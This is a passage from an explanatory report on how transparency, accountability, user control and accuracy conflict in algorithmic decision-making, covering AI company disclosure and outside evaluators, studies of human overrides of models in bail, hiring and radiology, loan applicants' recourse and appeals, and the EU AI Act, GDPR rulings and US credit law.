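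These trade-offs fit the wider pattern of conflicts that Cresswell surveyed, one of which affects accountability directly. An auditor checking whether a bank discriminates usually needs to know applicants' race, sex or age, which are the kinds of data that privacy rules protect. However, the survey gives accountability and human agency only one sentence each. It therefore offers good evidence about the trade-offs that explanations can involve, but almost none about whether stronger accountability or user control would involve any.

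### Secrecy at the leading AI companies

By one measure, AI companies disclosed much less in 2025 than in 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large models on 100 indicators, such as whether they describe their training data. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score does not mean that anyone can make a company act on what it discloses.

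Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but may be unable to share what they learn. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers between August and October. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In Casper and colleagues' terms, it had outside-the-box access without black-box access, the reverse of what most outside testers get.

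In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing but cannot assess it themselves.

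A related case suggests that redactions can affect what the public believes. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less certain and called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

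A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but does not rule out showing it privately to a parliamentary committee.

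Byrne's distinction is sound, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. White's letter does not explain why that risk would be too great. The refusal also leaves accountability split between two bodies. METR has seen the evidence and can ask questions and publish a judgement, but it cannot fine anyone. Members of Parliament can press for new laws, but they have to rely on METR's account for much of the evidence behind them.

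In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends giving a few evaluators deep access. Publishing some information would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, so the company gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and has them share their evidence and conclusions. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR probably learns far more this way than it would from public documents, and, judging by the White letter, full publication was never likely.

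But somebody also has to judge the evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can hardly tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies could choose the friendly kind. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. In Cotra's view, outsiders will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. In the Anthropic assessment, outsiders have to trust both the evaluators' honesty and their scientific judgement for most of the key evidence.

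### When the person in charge takes the blame

Giving users more control can leave them blamed for failures they had little control over, even though putting a named person in charge of each decision would seem to make accountability easier. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

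One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, which much of the public discussion afterwards focused on. Elish argues that this discussion paid too little attention to how automation had reduced the pilots' practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

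The operator may still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. Investigators also found that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but had not correctly identified her. They found too that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge the company.

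A bank can create the same problem without a crash. Suppose it requires a loan officer to review 200 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The officer cannot see how the model works and must give managers a written justification for overruling it. Officially, a human makes every decision. If the model wrongly refuses hundreds of people, the bank can blame the officer who confirmed the refusals, much as Bryson feared that companies would blame the AI.

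In Bovens's terms, the wrong actor then answers to the forum. The officer can describe what was on the screen but cannot justify the model or change it, and the managers who chose the model and set the pace of work may never have to explain themselves. To hold those managers to account, a supervisor needs records of how much time officers had, how often they overruled the model and what happened to the officers who did.

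## Does user control make decisions less accurate?

The effect of user control on accuracy depends mainly on who has control and what they know. Operators who override a model usually make its decisions less accurate, because most of them override it in the wrong cases. People who correct mistakes in their own files can make decisions more accurate. When users steer a recommender or a chatbot, the effect also depends on what counts as a good result.

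### When an override pays

Suppose a model is right in 9,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and an operator reverses 1,000 of its outputs. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one. If the model was wrong in 30% of the reversed cases, the operator corrects 300 errors and creates 700, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If the model was wrong in 60% of them, the operator corrects 600 and creates 400, and accuracy rises to 92%. In general,

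new accuracy = a + s(2q − 1),

where a is the model's accuracy, s is the share of outputs that the operator reverses, and q is the share of those in which the model was wrong. Accuracy stays the same when q is one half.

If an operator reversed 1,000 of 10,000 outputs at random from a model that is right 90% of the time, only 10% of the reversals would correct an error, and accuracy would drop to 82%. To break even, half of the reversals must correct errors, which is five times the rate of chance. Breaking even is harder with a more accurate model. If the model were right in 9,800 cases, an operator who reversed 1,000 outputs and caught all 200 errors would still lower accuracy from 98% to 92%.

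The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Say a default costs a bank €10,000 and a wrongly refused customer costs it €2,000 in lost profit. A loan officer who turns approvals into refusals saves the bank money if more than one in six of those applicants would have defaulted. An officer who turns refusals into approvals saves it money only if more than five in six of those applicants repay.

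### Judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

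It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so that judges working the same shifts saw similar defendants.
2. For each cutoff on the risk score, they compared judges who released different shares of the defendants below it. From that pattern they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
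3. This gave them the misconduct rate that the algorithm alone would have produced at any given rate of release.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge did not look inaccurate merely for being lenient.

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip.

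The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

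The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones, so it would be hard to let only them override the algorithm. Experience did not predict which judges were better, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A loan officer who spends an hour with a small business owner may have more to add.

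Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer, a useful gain for firms whose median worker left after 99 days.

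The researchers then measured how often each manager made an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

A manager might have made exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at higher-rated applicants who were passed over one month and hired there in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

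This is weaker evidence than the bail study, since nobody assigned managers to applicants at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. Among the workers whose output the firms recorded, the researchers found no sign that exceptions made up for shorter stays by bringing in faster workers. They caution that a manager's judgement could be more useful in skilled jobs or in teams.

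Operators who are free to override a model may still feel pressure to follow it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. One explanation is that releasing someone is safer for a judge who can point to official advice.

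*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. A low override rate may therefore mean that operators fear blame rather than that they agree with the model. Operators can be blamed even when they had little real control.

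### Can a person and a model do better together?

In principle, a radiologist with an AI tool should do at least as well as one without it, since they can always ignore the extra information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw chest X-rays alone or with an AI model's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the diagnoses that counted as correct.

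The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of its estimates and theirs would have had an AUC of 0.88. But seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

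The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes, one of which was giving the AI too little weight. They proved that this mistake alone cannot make a radiologist less accurate, because the advice still moves the diagnosis in the right direction, but not far enough.

The other mistake was double counting evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises the radiologist's estimate to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also gives 75%. A radiologist who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure. If the AI used only that shadow, the correct estimate is still 75%.

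The researchers calculated that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. A bank could do something similar by automating the clear applications and having officers judge the others without a score. The AI in the experiment was from 2019 and read only images. A current system that also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage, and better training might correct the double counting.

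The radiologists' results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

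| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between it and the loss in decision tasks was statistically significant. Part of the overall shortfall may come from the method, because picking whichever of the two scored higher in a limited test tends to select lucky scores. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between +0.46 and −0.54.

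One of the experiments used the same design for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which fits the evidence that explanations can encourage over-reliance.

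People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but the evidence is too limited to show that the approach works.

All of these experiments predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, human overrides will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. But the meta-analysis covers only the outcomes researchers chose to measure. A person who makes decisions slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they can explain a decision to the applicant or notice that the whole system has broken down.

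### Control that makes people use a model

When people are free to ignore a model, control also affects whether they use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 100, and paid them for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 places on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 places and 73% when they could replace half of the forecasts.

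People who had the option to adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more. They did change the forecasts, but those who rejected the model often did much worse. In an invented example, a bank's model is right 90% of the time, and its officers are right 80% of the time without it. If 32% of officers use the model unchanged, average accuracy is 83.2%. If 76% use an adjustable version, and their changes lower its accuracy to 88%, the average is about 86.1%. The average rises because more officers use the model, even though their changes make it slightly less accurate.

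A small amount of control was enough to make more people choose the model. In a second experiment with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 5 or 10 places and 68% when they could adjust them by 2 places.

These results are good evidence for allowing limited adjustments where operators can refuse to use a model. The case is weaker where a bank can require its use, although officers may find ways around a tool they dislike. Most participants were also ordinary people predicting strangers' scores, with at most $5 at stake. An adjustment of two places out of 100 gives users hardly any agency, and it may satisfy operators while leaving them unable to correct the serious errors they were supposed to catch.

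### When human oversight protects the system instead

Much of the case for human control is that a person will stop a bad decision, and several laws rely on this. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Green also found that the policies make faulty or controversial systems seem safe, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Lack of time is part of the problem. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that overseers "have many cases to review" and work to a tight schedule.

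Green proposes moving the main check on algorithms from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Such a review would need evidence like the bail study. A court that wanted to rely on judges' overrides as a safeguard would have to explain why most of the overrides in the study did harm. It could limit overrides, train judges to look at the facts that the best judges use, or drop the algorithm. Dropping it could also make decisions less accurate, since earlier research found that such algorithms can substantially outperform judges working alone.

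Green's proposal also has gaps. A review before adoption cannot catch a wrong address in one defendant's file, and agencies could learn to write justifications that satisfy reviewers without changing much. One judge in ten improved on the algorithm, so the failures of typical overseers don't show that nobody should be able to intervene. Institutional review seems better suited to deciding whether a system should exist and who may override it, but there still needs to be a way to correct errors in individual cases.

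### What applicants can change

Algorithmic recourse means that a person can change a model's decision by changing facts about themselves that are within their power. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, developed a way to test for it in models that add up weighted inputs. Suppose a bank computes

score = income − 2 × debts − 10 × missed payments,

with income and debts in thousands of euros and missed payments counted over the past year. It approves applicants who score at least 20. Someone with an income of €30,000, debts of €4,000 and one missed payment scores 30 − 8 − 10 = 12 and needs eight more points. They could pay off the €4,000, earn €8,000 more, or wait until the missed payment is more than a year old.

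The method searches all the changes a person could realistically make and finds the easiest one that leads to approval. It rules out impossible changes, such as becoming younger or having negative debts. For this kind of model, it can also prove when no realistic change would lead to approval. An applicant who already has no debts and no missed payments but earns €15,000 scores 15. If they cannot raise their income, they have no recourse, even if the bank explains its refusal carefully.

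Telling loan applicants what to change does not affect accuracy, because the model stays the same. Accuracy can fall if a bank redesigns the model to give more people recourse. For instance, the length of an applicant's credit history may predict default well, but applicants can only wait for it to grow. Dropping it from the model would give them more control but might make the predictions worse.

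Recourse can also go wrong after the bank gives its advice. If the bank retrains the model while the applicant is paying off debts, the same €4,000 may no longer be enough. And a change that raises the score does not always lower the risk. Paying off debts probably does both, but borrowing from a relative to clear them just before applying may only hide the risk.

### What happens when people contest a decision

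An applicant who contests a refusal may have information that the model and the loan officer lack, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else. In a study it reported to Congress in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and a fifth had a report corrected after they disputed it. Scores changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

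The same arithmetic applies to appeals as to overrides, so accuracy improves when more than half of the reversals are right. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them because of wrong data. On appeal, it reverses 50 of those 100 refusals, but also 20 correct ones, for a net gain of 30 correct decisions. If it had reversed 60 correct refusals, appeals would have made its decisions less accurate.

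Appeals correct only wrong refusals, because nobody complains about a loan they should not have received. A bank therefore needs its own checks for wrong approvals. In the example, 40 people with wrong data never appealed. Some of them may not have known there was anything to dispute, like the many refused applicants in the German survey who got no reason. A right to contest decisions therefore improves accuracy more when the bank also has to show people the data it used.

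### Steering recommenders and chatbots

A recommender's accuracy often means how well it predicts what someone will click on or watch. A person who asks for fewer diet videos may lower accuracy by this measure but like the recommendations more. It is then misleading to say that user control made the system less accurate, because the measure did not include what the person wanted.

Control can also be weaker than it looks. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had 22,722 volunteers install a tool that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. Pressing it sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics. Even if that is true,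 someone who presses "not interested" and keeps seeing similar videos has little control over the result.

Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment measured satisfaction as well as performance, although with a forecasting model instead of a recommender. All 818 participants had to use the model for ten forecasts, either unchanged, with adjustments of up to 10 places, or with complete freedom to change them. They then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model. People with limited freedom were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom, and they made better forecasts in the second round.

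Users steer a chatbot by deciding what to ask and what to mention. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the people without them.

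Users often left out important details, and they sometimes missed the right suggestion in the answer. Taking control away from them would not have solved the problem, because only they could describe the symptoms. Their omissions suggest that a chatbot should ask for missing information before it answers, which would keep people in control of the conversation and help them make better-informed choices. The three models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions.

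## What does the law require when the properties conflict?

European Union law sets a minimum for each of the four properties, but rarely a numerical one. It does not rank the properties or ban black-box models. The most relevant duties in the EU's AI Act will not apply to a bank's loan model until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, refused applicants in Europe must rely mainly on data protection and consumer credit law. The United States has no comparable general law on AI, but lenders there must tell refused applicants why they were refused.

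### What the AI Act demands of a high-risk system

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own loan model is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The most relevant articles here are *Article 13*, *Article 14*, *Article 15* and *Article 86*, which the Commission publishes separately.

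| Article | Property | Required level | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Transparency | Enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly | Deployer |
| 14 | User agency | Effective oversight, in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Deployer's staff |
| 15 | Accuracy | "Appropriate", consistent and stated in the instructions | Deployer |
| 86 | Transparency | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected |

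Article 13 requires a vendor to give the bank, but not the applicant, instructions that cover the model's purpose, its tested accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the model's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", which suggests that a system may lack that ability.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's output too readily), and override or stop the system. But the article does not require anyone to review every loan decision or to show that overrides improve results. A bank could give its officers all these powers and still find that the officers make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces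 or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this in policing and border control.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify which measure to use, such as AUC or calibration. It calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Its wording is stronger on errors and faults, to which systems must be "as resilient as possible". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify legal shortcomings in both. A language model that reads two almost identical payslips differently could have difficulty meeting the consistency requirement.

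A black-box model can comply with these articles. If the model is too complex to follow, the vendor can still supply test results, warnings and a tool that helps staff interpret its outputs. A vendor can also keep its formula secret from the bank and the public, but not always from the authorities. They can demand the documentation, and they can demand the source code if the documentation and their own tests are not enough to judge whether the model complies.

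None of these requirements ranks above another. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires a system to meet all of them, taking into account its purpose and the state of the art. High accuracy therefore cannot make up for missing oversight. Of the four ways to combine properties, this is closest to setting a minimum level for each, but the Act mostly leaves others to set those levels.

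Article 9 of the Act addresses conflicts by requiring a provider to consider how the requirements interact and seek "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. The technical documentation must also record any trade-offs the provider made in choosing how to comply. The Expert Group had asked for such records in its guidelines, and the Act makes them a legal duty for high-risk systems. The provider keeps these records for the authorities, so applicants will not normally see them.

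The reference to the state of the art could affect the choice of model. EBMs ranked borrowers almost as well as the best black boxes on several credit datasets, so a supervisor might ask a bank why it chose a model that its staff find harder to interpret. The bank could answer that its staff have all the information they need. The Act does not require it to use the most interpretable model available.

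The Act may not cover some very simple models. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and its introductory text excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A bank's scorecard is probably outside the definition if an employee chose the points by hand, but it is harder to classify if a program learned them from past loans.

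### Which duties apply in December 2026?

Articles 13 to 15 should have applied to loan models from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular uses of AI; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
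| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including lending and hiring |
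| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws |

A loan model in use before December 2027 may stay exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. A bank could keep an opaque model for years, and would have a reason not to replace it with a more accurate or more readable one.

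It is unclear whether applicants can already use Article 86. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a loan model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that credit scoring's listing in Annex III is enough. A bank could reply that no loan model is legally high-risk yet, or that the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

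The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these texts in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second one that August. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, so developers had no harmonised standard for how accurate or transparent a loan model must be.

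The Omnibus changed the timetable more than the duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the core obligations are intact. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. One change does affect oversight, because companies that provide or use AI now only have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

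The Omnibus also eased the conflict between protecting sensitive data, such as ethnicity, and auditing a model for discrimination. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to other providers and to deployers such as banks. They may use the data only if no other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This favours the audit over privacy, but only as far as the audit strictly requires, and it does not oblige the newly included companies to look for bias.

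### When is a credit score a decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to loan models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the applicant explicitly consents, or a law allows it. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant put their case to a person and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

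A German case tested what counts as a decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's final step had counted as the decision, applicants would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA had calculated their score, because the bank did not know.

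The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing a loan officer at the end of an automated process, because a score that the officer nearly always follows counts as the decision. An officer who weighs each case on its merits can take the decision outside Article 22, but the experiments on overrides suggest that this may make decisions less accurate. The safeguards in Article 22 fit that evidence better, because an applicant who contests a refusal may have facts that the model lacked.

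Two other laws cover cases in which an officer makes the final decision. Article 86 applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that this makes it secondary to the GDPR. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, may further limit Article 86's role in loan decisions. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the directive lets the consumer ask a person for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. It covers most consumer loans but not mortgages.

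### How much must a company explain?

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, relying on trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. The City of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but declined because it thought the agency had already provided enough information. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which pointed out that the information CK had received suggested very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that led to the refusal. The court asked the EU Court of Justice what an explanation must contain and how to treat trade secrets.

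The Court answered in February 2025. Its reasoning on explanations had four main steps:

1. The "logic involved" covers the procedure and principles by which a company uses someone's data to reach a particular result.
2. The right to this information exists partly so that people can use their right to contest a decision. Someone who cannot understand how the result came about cannot contest it properly.
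3. The GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed account of every step in the calculation.
4. The company must therefore explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to their data.

The Court added that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. In the earlier example of a bank that requires 20 points, the bank could tell an applicant with 12 points that they would have been approved if they had paid off debts of €4,000. The bank can find this out even if the model is a black box, by changing the entry for debts and running the model again.

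Under the ruling, a bank that uses an interpretable model may still fail the test if it only sends out its formula. Banks that use LIME or similar methods also face a risk, because if the explanation does not match the model, the bank has arguably not explained what it applied. The Court did not rule on particular methods. The four SCHUFA cases are back before the court in Dresden, and whether the bureau has explained enough remains open.

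The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. A company that objects to revealing information it considers a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Byrne's request for a confidential copy of METR's assessment of Anthropic follows the same principle.

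The procedure protects secrets only if companies and authorities use it promptly. CK's dispute, over a €10 phone contract, was still in court more than five years after the agency lost its appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must likewise enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

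### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so adding a loan officer to an automated process does not remove it.

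The official commentary on Regulation B suggests how to find the reasons for a denial in a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for payment history, where those people average 30, and 20 for income, where they average 28. Payment history is the main reason, with a gap of 25 points, and income comes next, with a gap of 8. Lenders may use other methods that give similar results, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

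This calculation is easy for a scorecard or a GAM, but a black box needs a post-hoc method to estimate how much each factor contributed to the decision, and different methods can give different answers. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, said that a lender may not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. But circulars only set out how the bureau interprets the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so a lender that cannot identify its reasons would still violate that duty.

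American applicants therefore have a firm right to know why they were refused credit, but less control over what happens next. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives them no right to have a person review the refusal, though they can dispute errors in their credit reports under a separate law.

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments from the largest AI developers. In September 2026 companies signed a set of these commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. The Accord could make these companies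 more accountable, but because it is voluntary, it gives the auditors no power to penalise them, and it does not help an applicant who is refused a loan.

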